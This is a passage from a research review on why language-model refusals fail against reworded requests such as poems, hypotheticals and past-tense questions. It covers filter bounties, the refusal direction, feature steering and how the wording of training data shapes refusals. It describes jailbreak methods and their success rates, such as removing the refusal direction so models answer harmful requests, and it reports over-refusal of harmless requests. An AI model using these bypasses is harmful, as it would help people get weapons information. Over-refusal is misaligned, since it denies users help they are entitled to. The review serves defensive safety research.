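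Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to people who could get past it. It invited 405 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so the team built an improved version.

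In an automated test about chemical weapons, the improved system, which used classifiers as filters, refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though they added 23.7% to the computing needed to produce replies. The improvement in blocking jailbreaks came entirely from the classifiers, but someone who could see only the final replies might have credited it to Constitutional AI.

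Classifiers of this kind probably explain little of Claude's low attack success rate on the converted poems, because the ones Sharma and colleagues tested covered weapons, only one of the benchmark's 12 types of harm. The classifiers could have had more effect on the hand-written set, where eight of the 20 poems concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bisconti and colleagues didn't separate refusals by a filter from refusals by a model.

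OpenAI's o1 models show how input filters can distort a comparison between styles. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that filters blocked an average of 78% of present-tense requests to these models but only 27% of past-tense ones. If a model behind those filters answered half the harmful requests that reached it in either tense, its measured ASR would be 11% for the present tense and about 37% for the past tense, even though the model itself refused both at the same rate.

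The o1 models themselves were probably sensitive to tense as well. According to the GPT-4 judge, with up to 20 attempts, past-tense questions succeeded 84% of the time against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview, compared with 3% and 2% for direct requests. But part of that increase must have come from the filters letting more requests through. Like the models' refusals, the filters were less reliable against reworded requests than plain ones.

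Models that anyone can download make it easier to isolate the effect of training, because researchers can run them without the developer's filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did much worse on the poems than the GPT-5 models. The gpt-oss training may have been less effective against verse, or GPT-5 may have had filters that gpt-oss lacked. OpenAI could test this by running GPT-5 on the same poems with any filters switched off.

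## What inside a model makes wording matter

A model can fail to refuse a reworded request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Experiments on open models suggest that the model often still detects the harm when a request is rephrased as a question or a hypothetical. The effect of verse is harder to explain, because verse usually also replaces the explicit words that refusals partly depend on.

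### Two explanations for failed refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Models learn to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to open its reply with cheerful agreement. That instruction looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. When the researchers had GPT-4 open with a plain greeting instead, the attack stopped working.

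The other reason is mismatched generalisation, the gap in safety training that Bisconti and colleagues blame for the success of poems. The main example in *Jailbroken* was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in it, probably because it appeared in their ordinary training text. Their safety training probably included no examples of refusing encoded requests.

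The two explanations differ on when a style should weaken refusals. If the problem is competing objectives, a style should weaken them when it gives the model a stronger reason to answer, as a curious tone might, even if the style is common in safety training. If the problem is mismatched generalisation, a style should weaken refusals when it is rare in safety training but the model still understands it. Training on examples in that style should then help.

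Models refuse harmful commands more reliably than harmful hypotheticals. Post-training gives many models more practice at obeying commands than at answering questions, so if the pull towards following instructions were the main problem, we might expect harmful commands to succeed most often. The finding is therefore rough evidence for mismatched generalisation, but both problems could affect the same prompt. For example, a poem can be an unusual input and also end with an explicit instruction.

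Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem. Size doesn't change the objectives, and it may widen the mismatch, since a more capable model can handle more kinds of input.

### How much grammar matters

Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of eight families. Their eight grammatical forms include commands, hypotheticals, questions in three tenses, plain statements, passive questions and requests built around a noun, such as "the baking of a layer cake".

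Hypotheticals were the most effective form. Switching to them from commands raised the attack success rate over ten attempts in every model, with increases ranging from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. In three of the eight model families, the increase was larger for the bigger model, so larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the switch.

For Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model tested separately, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points with a single reply generated without randomness.

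### Detecting harm without refusing

Each layer of a model represents every token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can compare these lists to see which prompts a model represents similarly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared them at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins.

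When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, its activations resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. So the activations still carried information about the harm, but that information didn't lead to a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the activations to test whether models represent harm and refusal separately. They gave models harmless requests and asked them whether each request could cause harm. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for harm tended to change the answer from no to yes. Pushing them towards the pattern for refusal generally left the answer at no, even though the same push made models refuse harmless requests. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that models represent the safety of a request and the decision to answer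 it almost independently.

The same separation appears when a request is framed as role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that the difference inside the model between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins.

To see whether models also detect harm across grammatical forms, Klerings and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. They averaged a model's activations over harmful commands to get a typical harmful pattern, μ_harmful, and did the same for harmless commands to get μ_benign. The probe gives a new prompt with activations h the score

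cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_benign)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The probe labels the prompt harmful if the score, averaged over the model's layers, is zero or more.

The researchers built the probe from 70% of the requests, phrased as commands, and tested it on the other 30% in all eight forms. It was right about 70% of the time in every form, compared with 50% for guessing, but the rate of harmful answers varied widely between forms. They conclude that the models still recognise harm in unfamiliar forms but fail to act on it.

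The probe gives this conclusion only moderate support. It misclassifies about three in ten prompts, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether those errors are concentrated among the harmful requests that the models answered. If they are, the models may not have recognized the harm in those requests. The probe's accuracy may be low partly because the harmless prompts were chosen to resemble the harmful ones.

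The probe may also respond to something other than harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn instruction patterns and trigger words. Trigger words could explain the result here, because changing a prompt's grammar leaves most of its vocabulary in place. For example, "How did people bake layer cakes?" still mentions baking and cakes. Instruction patterns can't easily explain it, because the probe worked on forms that weren't in its training data.

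Another of their experiments suggests that the form of a request affects how a model represents harm. They tested models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when they represent something harmful. Harmful commands reliably triggered the defence, but the same requests in other forms mostly got an ordinary refusal instead. If the models represented harm identically in every form, all of the requests should have triggered it.

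Some prompts also weaken the harm signal directly. *HARC* (2026) compared three kinds of attack. One suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, while the other two suppressed the harm signal as the model processed the prompt. The model therefore detects harm without refusing in some failures but not in others.

### The refusal direction

Researchers need a measure of how close a model is to refusing before they can connect grammar to refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one that worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. The result, r, is the refusal direction. They calculated it at several layers and positions and kept the version that controlled refusal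 best.

The strength of the refusal signal in a prompt with activations x is

R = x · r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose activations were only two numbers long and r̂ was (0.6, 0.8). If the command for a cake recipe produced the activations (5, 5), R would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If the couplet produced (3, 1), R would be 2.6. A model that refused whenever R reached 5 would turn down the command and answer the couplet.

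Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction affects whether models refuse. When they removed it from the activations, models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Changing a request's grammar can weaken this signal. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found in *Question, Then Affirm* that turning a statement into a question lowered the signal in 99 of 105 cases in a model with 27 billion parameters.

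### Turning up the signal for a command

Klerings and colleagues studied what contributes to the refusal signal. Activations mix many concepts together, so the researchers separated the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. A feature might represent a topic, a tone or a grammatical form. A language model labels the features, but the labels are only rough guides to what the features represent.

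They searched the early layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that would raise the refusal signal if strengthened. They kept those whose activity differed between commands and hypotheticals in a separate collection of text, then picked candidates whose labels mentioned grammar or phrasing. They focused on one labelled as representing imperative verbs and command-related expressions.

Without any intervention, the model gave harmful answers to 97 of the 700 harmful requests that weren't commands. When the researchers strengthened the "imperative" feature, all 97 answers became refusals. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned 18% of them into refusals on average.

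The reverse worked much less well. Weakening the feature in 100 harmful commands, all of which the model had refused, led to harmful answers in only 8% of cases. In another 23%, the model gave a harmless answer, such as a reflective essay in reply to a request for a hateful blog post.

They found similar features in two larger models. The table shows the effect of strengthening each feature on requests the model had answered, and of weakening it on harmful commands the model had refused.

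| Model | Label of the feature | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Answered harmless look-alikes that became refusals | Refused harmful commands that became answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Imperative verbs and commands | 100% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Instructions | 97% | 58% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Getting guidance or instructions | 98% | 44% | 3% |

Strengthening the feature in Gemma-2 2B made the model refuse more than half of the harmless look-alike requests it had previously answered, which is a reason not to treat the feature as a fix.

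The random features are a weak comparison because the researchers chose the "imperative" feature for its ability to raise the refusal signal. A better control would be a feature that raises the signal just as much but is unrelated to grammar. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between 100% and 18% comes from the feature's link to commands.

The other features tested also cast doubt on grammar as the full explanation. Two with labels about phrases beginning "how to" turned 96% and 91% of the harmful answers into refusals, and one labelled as queries or requests for information and suggestions turned 78%. None of those labels describes a command. These features may all represent someone asking for instructions, which is partly a matter of meaning.

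The difference between strengthening and weakening the refusal signal is also hard to interpret, because the researchers set the two strengths by different rules. They chose the setting that raised the signal most to cause refusals, but the weakest setting that brought it below its average for answered requests to prevent them, so the model wouldn't drift off topic. A stronger setting for preventing refusals might have produced more harmful answers or more nonsense.

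Rewording the same 100 commands as hypotheticals drew 24 harmful answers from Gemma-2 2B. The 8% from weakening this one feature reproduces at most a third of that effect, so hypothetical phrasing probably does more than remove the signal for a command.

### Harm and familiar form together

Klerings and colleagues call the mechanism a "soft AND-gate". An ordinary AND-gate turns on only if both of its inputs are on. In their account, the inputs are harm and the form of a command, and a model refuses most reliably when it detects both. Their tests suggest that form alone isn't enough, since three models refused at most 1% of ordinary harmless commands.

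The word "soft" matters because a model can refuse a request that lacks the familiar form. Gemma-2 2B refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests phrased as statements, so the conclusion that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal" is too strong.

Adding the effects of harm and phrasing would fit the results about as well as a gate. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 5. Asking for the forbidden cake recipe adds 4 for harm, and phrasing the request as a command adds 3. The model refuses the command, which totals 7, but answers the same request phrased as a question, which totals 4. It also answers a harmless command about the history of cake, which adds only 1 for harm and so totals 4. If we strengthen the command signal in the question by 3, the total rises to 7 and the model refuses. If we halve the command signal in the original command, the total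 falls to 5.5 and the model still refuses.

Neither RLHF nor Constitutional AI automatically prevents a model from learning a rule that relies on a request's form as well as its harm. If most of the harmful requests in training share a familiar form, such a rule earns almost as much reward as one that relies on harm alone. The data audit and retraining by Klerings and colleagues provide evidence on whether the wording of the data causes this, but only a comparison of models trained by different methods could show whether one method makes the rule less likely.

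### What verse changes

Sorokoletova and colleagues studied why verse weakens refusals in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used nearly the same 1,200 pairs of prompts as the earlier experiment on verse. The model gave unsafe replies to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems.

Sorokoletova and colleagues first tried to find out which poetic device caused the unsafe replies. Using 30 of the pairs, they removed devices such as alliteration, metre and rhyme from poems that had drawn unsafe replies, and added them to prose that the model had refused. No device was necessary or sufficient for an unsafe reply. On average, changing one device flipped the safety label in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme, for example, turned 5 of the 30 unsafe replies into refusals.

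That 16% may overstate the devices' effect, because removing rhyme from a poem also changes its words, rhythm and often sentence structure, and even ordinary paraphrases flip some replies. Thirty pairs are also too few to rank the devices reliably or rule out small effects.

Vocabulary had a more consistent effect than rhyme. The safety labels changed when the researchers put the explicit harmful terms from the prose back into the poems and took them out of the prose. Swapping in moderately neutral terms didn't change the labels. The researchers don't report how many labels changed, so we can't compare the size of this effect with that of rhyme. But the result fits the earlier finding that added rhyme succeeded only where it had replaced a telltale word.

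Verse can remove words that a change of grammar leaves in place. The couplet about buttered tins asks what makes "the golden layers grow" and never mentions cake. A model that relies partly on the word "cake" would find it harder to recognize the topic there than in "How did people bake layer cakes?" Verse could therefore weaken the detection of harm as well as the step from detection to refusal.

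Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse succeeds because unusual style and softened vocabulary add up. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effects without a prose control that uses the same softened vocabulary.

They also examined attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. They recorded attention over the first 50 tokens of each reply and summarized it in 72 numbers. Each is the average attention to one of six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content or punctuation, in one group of layers during one stage of the reply.

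A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell whether a prompt was verse or prose with 98.5% accuracy. Classifiers that predicted whether the reply was safe were only 67.3% accurate for prose and 65.8% for verse, and more complex ones did no better. The researchers infer that the model recognises verse but that this recognition is largely separate from the processing that leads to a refusal.

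The classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that the model has anything like a concept of poetry. Verse and prose differ in obvious ways, and the most useful clues for the classifier were attention to punctuation and to function words such as "the" and "of". A short program that counted line breaks might do nearly as well.

The low accuracy for safety may also have a simple explanation, which is that the classifier lacks much of the relevant information. By the fiftieth token, a reader could usually tell whether the model was refusing, but the classifier is right only two-thirds of the time. The information is probably either blurred by averaging or located outside attention, in components that Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge they didn't examine.

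These classifiers also don't show whether the model detected harm in the poems, because every prompt was harmful and the classifiers predicted only whether the reply was safe. Researchers could test this with the probe that Klerings and colleagues used on grammatical forms, building it from harmful and harmless prose and testing it on harmful and harmless poems. If the probe worked as well on poems as on prose, the failure would more likely lie between detecting the harm and refusing. If it were much less accurate on poems, that would suggest that verse keeps the model from detecting the harm.

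### More than one mechanism

Refusals are more varied than a single refusal direction can capture, though it is a useful simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusals of hateful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and incomplete questions. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, with cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

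But strengthening any of the 11 had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the main difference was in how they worded the refusals. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a topic or style of refusal. In experiments on wording, a feature that raises the refusal signal may therefore be acting on the shared core, and changes of wording may not normally affect refusals through that feature.

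Different kinds of prompt may also defeat refusals through different mechanisms, so an explanation that works for hypotheticals may fail for verse. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from a model's activations on a prompt whether an attack would succeed. On types of attack seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate in five open models, and over 80% in three of them. On types left out of training, their average accuracy was usually below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing.

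Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The main steering experiment used a model with 2 billion parameters, and the study of verse used one with 14 billion. Joad and colleagues, who studied models with 7 to 9 billion, caution that much larger models may have richer or more redundant mechanisms for refusal. Outside researchers can't check this in Claude or GPT models because they can't read or alter the activations.

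## How the wording of training examples shapes refusals

If most of the harmful requests in a model's refusal training are commands, the model can learn to treat a command as one sign that it should refuse. Adding harmful requests in other forms makes refusals much more reliable in those forms, but there is little evidence that the benefit extends to forms left out of training. Training on many harmless requests in one style can also weaken refusals of harmful requests in that style.

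### How a classifier learns the wrong clue

Suppose the developer who wants no cake recipes trains a simple classifier on 200 requests. It should refuse 100 of them, all commands, and answer the other 100, of which 80 are commands and 20 are questions. The classifier has two clues. One is the word "cake", which is nine times as common in the requests it should refuse. The other is the form of the request. If it treats the clues as independent, then for any request that mentions cake,

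odds of refusal = 9 × (refused examples in that form + 1) / (answered examples in that form + 1)

Adding 1 to each count is a standard correction for small numbers. Without it, the odds for questions would be zero, and the classifier would answer every question about cake.

The odds of refusal for "Write instructions for baking a layer cake" are 9 × 101/81, or about 11 to 1, which is a 92% chance. The odds for "How did people bake layer cakes?" are 9 × 1/21, which is a 30% chance. The table shows what happens when the developer changes the mix of refused examples and keeps the answered ones the same.

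| Refused examples | Chance of refusing the command | Chance of refusing the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 commands | 92% | 30% |
| 50 commands, 50 questions | 85% | 96% |
| 80 commands, 20 questions | 90% | 90% |

Splitting the refused examples evenly between questions and commands fixes the questions but makes the command slightly less safe, because most of the answered examples are still commands. Form stops being a clue to whether to refuse only in the last row, where the refused and answered examples have the same mix of forms.

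*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar flaw in VLGuard, a real dataset for training models that answer questions about images. Over 80% of the dataset's harmless requests began with "what", while "share" appeared only in harmful ones. A model fine-tuned on VLGuard refused nearly all of the dataset's harmful requests in their original wording. When the researchers reworded each request once to begin with "what", 29% succeeded. Paraphrases without that opening still failed, so the first word was responsible. For the same reason, the model refused harmless requests that began with "share".

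### What the audits found

Klerings and colleagues looked for a similar imbalance in the post-training data of three open model families. The table gives the share of English prompts that ended in a command at each stage.

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

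Between 96% and 97% of the final sentences were also in the active voice. But these figures cover all the training prompts, most of which are harmless. The safety portions of the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 data were more evenly split, so the audit doesn't show that these models learned to refuse mainly from commands. It also didn't count hypotheticals, the form that weakened refusals most.

### Retraining on varied requests

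To test whether the wording of safety data affects refusals, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B three times on a tenth of the Tulu-3 data. One run had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, all written as commands in one run and in a mixture of grammatical forms in the other. The table shows the ASR with ten attempts per request.

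| Form of harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Built around a noun | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

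Refusals learned from commands carried over well to statements, partly to questions and hardly at all to hypotheticals. When the training examples mixed different wordings, the attack success rate for hypotheticals fell from 85% to 8%, and the average across the eight forms fell from 41% to 12%. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

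But the ASR for commands rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues say this was probably because replacing some of the commands with other forms left fewer examples of refusing a command, and because the rest of the data still consisted mostly of commands to obey. About 100 of every 10,000 training examples were safety examples. If the eight forms were equally common, only 12 or 13 of those were commands, compared with roughly 7,000 ordinary commands that the model learned to follow. The toy classifier became less safe on commands for the same reason.

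A developer could probably avoid much of this drawback by keeping all the original commands and adding the other forms. The researchers didn't try this, but they suggest the drawback might shrink with more training data.

The wording of the safety examples can't explain the whole gap between commands and hypotheticals, because the run without safety examples already had an ASR of 38% for commands and 90% for hypotheticals. The model may have picked up some tendency to refuse commands from its pretraining text, or it may have given less useful answers to commands.

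The experiment also didn't test forms that were missing from training. The same model, following the same instructions, wrote both the mixed training examples and the test requests. A low ASR on hypotheticals therefore shows that a model can learn to refuse them when training includes them, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle verse. Klerings and colleagues don't report how often the retrained models refused harmless requests.

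### Training on past-tense refusals

A 2024 experiment measured this drawback in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded 50 harmful requests as 394 past-tense questions and paired each question with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that". They fine-tuned the model on a mix of these examples and ordinary conversations, then tested it on 50 other harmful requests, with 20 attempts each.

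| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR, GPT-4 judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

After training, the model also refused new harmful requests written in the same tense as the training examples. Making refusals 5% of the training data was enough to stop the attack on all 50 test requests, and raising that share further only increased over-refusal. Every run used the same number of refusals, so the increase came from including fewer ordinary conversations.

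The over-refusal test used borderline harmless requests written as commands, so it shows that training on past-tense refusals made the model more cautious in general, but not how the model treated sincere questions about history. The model could have refused those even more often, because every past-tense question the researchers added to the training data came with a refusal.

### When harmless examples weaken refusals

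The opposite problem arises when a style is common in harmless training data. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied phrases such as "create a list of" and "write a poem to", which specify the style of the reply. Their poem test therefore used plainly worded requests for a poem, unlike the test by Bisconti and colleagues, which used requests written as poems.

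They first removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests and tested 36 models on both versions. In 32 of the models, the attack success rate was higher with the phrases. But without the phrase, "create a list of layer cake recipes" becomes "layer cake recipes", which is barely a request, so some of the difference may come from how clearly the user asked for something.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on 1,000 harmless instructions in a single style. The attack success rate (ASR) rose most on harmful requests in the same style. Training on requests for lists raised the ASR even when the test requests asked for lists in different words, so the model had learned more than a fixed phrase. Mixing in harmless instructions without the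 style made the increase smaller.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples rewritten in the style of the fine-tuning data. They tested it with 10,000 harmless instructions per style and compared it with adding safety examples in their ordinary, varied wording. The table gives the change in Llama's ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the style used for fine-tuning.

| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
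|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples prevented most of the increase in ASR in most styles. The largest remaining increase was for poems, where the ASR was still 16.6 points higher than before fine-tuning. Matching the style lowered the ASR further in every case, from 0.4 points for lists to 27.1 for Shakespearean English. SafeStyle models followed harmless instructions about as well as the others, but the researchers didn't test whether they refused harmless requests that look harmful.

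Xiao and colleagues also conclude that SafeStyle works on styles unseen during training, but their evidence is weak. They fine-tuned Llama on news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in ASR over all six styles. With news stories, ordinary safety examples lowered the average by 1.0 points and SafeStyle lowered it by 1.6. With legal documents, the reductions were 0.9 and 1.5. SafeStyle's advantage is 0.6 points in both cases, and the average includes the style used in training. In the table above, SafeStyle beat ordinary examples by 12.7 points on news stories and 18.2 on legal documents. Those gaps alone should have given it an advantage of 2 to 3 points in a six-style average. If the two sets of results are comparable, SafeStyle did slightly worse than ordinary examples, on average, on the other five styles.

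### Can one imbalance explain both findings?

Klerings and colleagues attribute missed refusals to forms that are rare among refused training examples, while Xiao and colleagues point to styles that are common among harmless requests. The toy classifier's odds of refusal depend on the ratio of refused to answered examples in each form, which suggests that both explanations describe the same imbalance.

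If the cake developer's data contains no couplets, the ratio for couplets is 1/1, and the classifier has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful couplet that mentions cake. Adding 100 harmless couplets lowers the ratio to 1/101 and the chance of refusal to 8%. Harmless data alone weakens the refusal, much as it did in Llama. The ratio also accounts for the higher ASR on commands after Klerings and colleagues retrained on mixed forms.

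But the ratio doesn't predict refusals correctly in other cases. With 50 refusals among 10,000 harmless poems, the toy classifier would refuse a harmful poem only about 4% of the time, yet 50 examples were enough to protect Llama. Unlike the classifier, a language model can learn to refuse harmful requests within a particular style. Llama had also learned to refuse before this training, so a few examples may have been enough to maintain that behavior.

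The ratio also does not easily explain the results for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3. Their safety data has a larger share of questions than the rest of their data, so refusals are probably more common among questions than among commands. If only the ratio mattered, these models should refuse harmful questions at least as reliably as harmful commands. Instead, Klerings and colleagues found that refusals in both families still depended on grammatical form, which they attribute to the many ordinary commands in the rest of the data. Yet they also use ordinary commands to explain why harmful commands succeeded more often in the retraining experiment. It is hard to see how the same imbalance could have opposite effects on refusals.

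The ratio also doesn't predict which styles raise the ASR before any further training. When Xiao and colleagues added style phrases to 50 harmful requests, asking for Shakespearean English raised the average ASR across the 36 models by 28.7 points, while asking for a list raised it by 1.5. Lists are surely far more common than Shakespearean English in harmless training data, so something else must explain the larger effect. Perhaps the models' training included hardly any refusals in that style.

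So the balance within each form helps predict how further training will change a model's refusals, but not how sensitive the model is to begin with. A more useful principle for developers may be to include both harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. The 50 SafeStyle examples provided the harmful requests for such a contrast.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal training makes a model refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from requests in a safety dataset while keeping as much of the wording as possible. For the cake developer, "Write instructions for baking a layer cake" might become "Write instructions for washing a cake tin". A Llama-3 model trained only on the original requests and refusals refused all the harmless versions, up from 4% before training. Adding general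 harmless data with 80% of the training weight reduced the rate only to 71%.

One reason for this spread, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, is that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. The paper found that a small Qwen model began to refuse even ordinary harmless prompts early in safety training.

Xue and colleagues then used 248 of their harmless versions as training data in place of about 22,000 general instructions. The model's refusal rate on hard but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, fell from almost 100% to 59%, still well above the 17% measured before any safety training. But the ASR on SORRY-Bench also rose, from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before safety training. With reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning, the matched data again reduced over-refusal but raised the ASR on SORRY-Bench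 from 8% to 25%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify replies.

Developers can apply the same idea to disguised requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes adding harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, such as those using role-play or hypothetical framing, together with helpful answers. For verse, developers could pair poems that make harmful requests with refusals, and similar harmless poems with answers. Either RLHF or Constitutional AI could use such pairs.

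### How the training refusals are worded

The wording of the refusals matters too, at least for over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the replies in a safety dataset into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the safety replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones and on 100 harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct.

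| Safety replies in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, without naming the request | 66% | 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 5% |

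Dropping the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal. Harmful answers rose by only a few per 100 replies, which could be chance. A friendly opening caused nearly as much over-refusal as an apology, so using a fixed opening seems to matter more than the opening's meaning. A model can learn to produce the same first words whenever a request contains a risky word, regardless of the rest of the request.

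Kim and Kim added stock refusals only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's rate of answering harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. When the word was "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%. But the rate for questions containing "money" also fell to 42% when they chose any of the other words, so most of that drop did not depend on the word chosen.

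These results partly support the argument that Constitutional AI ties refusals more closely to the content of a request by having the model explain them. Explanations helped most when they named what the user had asked for. But adding an explanation after a stock refusal produced even more over-refusal than the stock refusal alone, so explanations are of little use to a developer if they all begin the same way.

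It is less clear that reasons make refusals more robust to style. On four tests that include jailbreaks, Llama's average attack success rate was 20% when it was trained on reasons only, 21% when a stock refusal came before the reasons, and 25% when it was trained on a stock refusal alone. But Kim and Kim don't break these results down by the style of the request.

### Rewriting the request instead

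A developer can also change the input instead of the model. Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each emotional request in a neutral style before passing it to the tested model. Ideally, this rewriting would turn the couplet about buttered tins back into a plain request for a cake recipe, which the model reliably refuses. The table shows their results averaged over 16 models.

| Collection | Original wording | Emotional rewrites | After neutral rewriting |
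|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On HarmBench, neutral rewriting brought the attack success rate (ASR) almost back to its original level. Panda and Rai take the reductions as causal evidence that style itself drives much of the attacks' success. On JailbreakHub, however, the ASR fell far below that of the original requests, which suggests another explanation. GPT-4.1 probably removed jailbreak tricks along with the emotion, and it may also have softened some of the requests. The emotional rewrites also seem to have had 11 chances to succeed, and if the neutral versions had fewer, that alone would explain part of the drop.

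Neutral rewriting works with models trained by any method, but it needs a second model that understands what the disguised request is asking for. If that model misread the couplet, it could turn it into a harmless question about baking powder, or keep the vague wording that had got past the refusal. Panda and Rai tested only tones, not verse, and didn't consider attackers who adapt their requests to the rewriting step. They also don't report how rewriting affects harmless requests, where tone can be part of what the user wants. For example, someone who asks for help with a sad poem about a collapsed cake might get a cheerful recipe.

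## Comparisons of training methods on the same base model

No published study appears to have trained the same base model separately with RLHF and Constitutional AI, then tested both versions on changes in input style. The closest experiments compare human labels with machine labels, or different ways of learning from labels. Most test new topics or a mixture of attacks instead of new styles.

To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same pretrained model, because models learn different things from ordinary text before any safety training. They would also need to train with the same harmful prompts in each case. Otherwise, one model might refuse harmful requests in verse more reliably only because its training data included some poems.

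Even then, the results could be hard to interpret. Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) is 10% on prose and 40% on verse under method A, and 2% and 8% under method B. Verse quadruples the rate under both methods, so B may simply refuse more overall. But B looks much less sensitive to style when the differences are measured in percentage points, because verse adds 30 points under A and only 6 under B.

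### Human and machine labels

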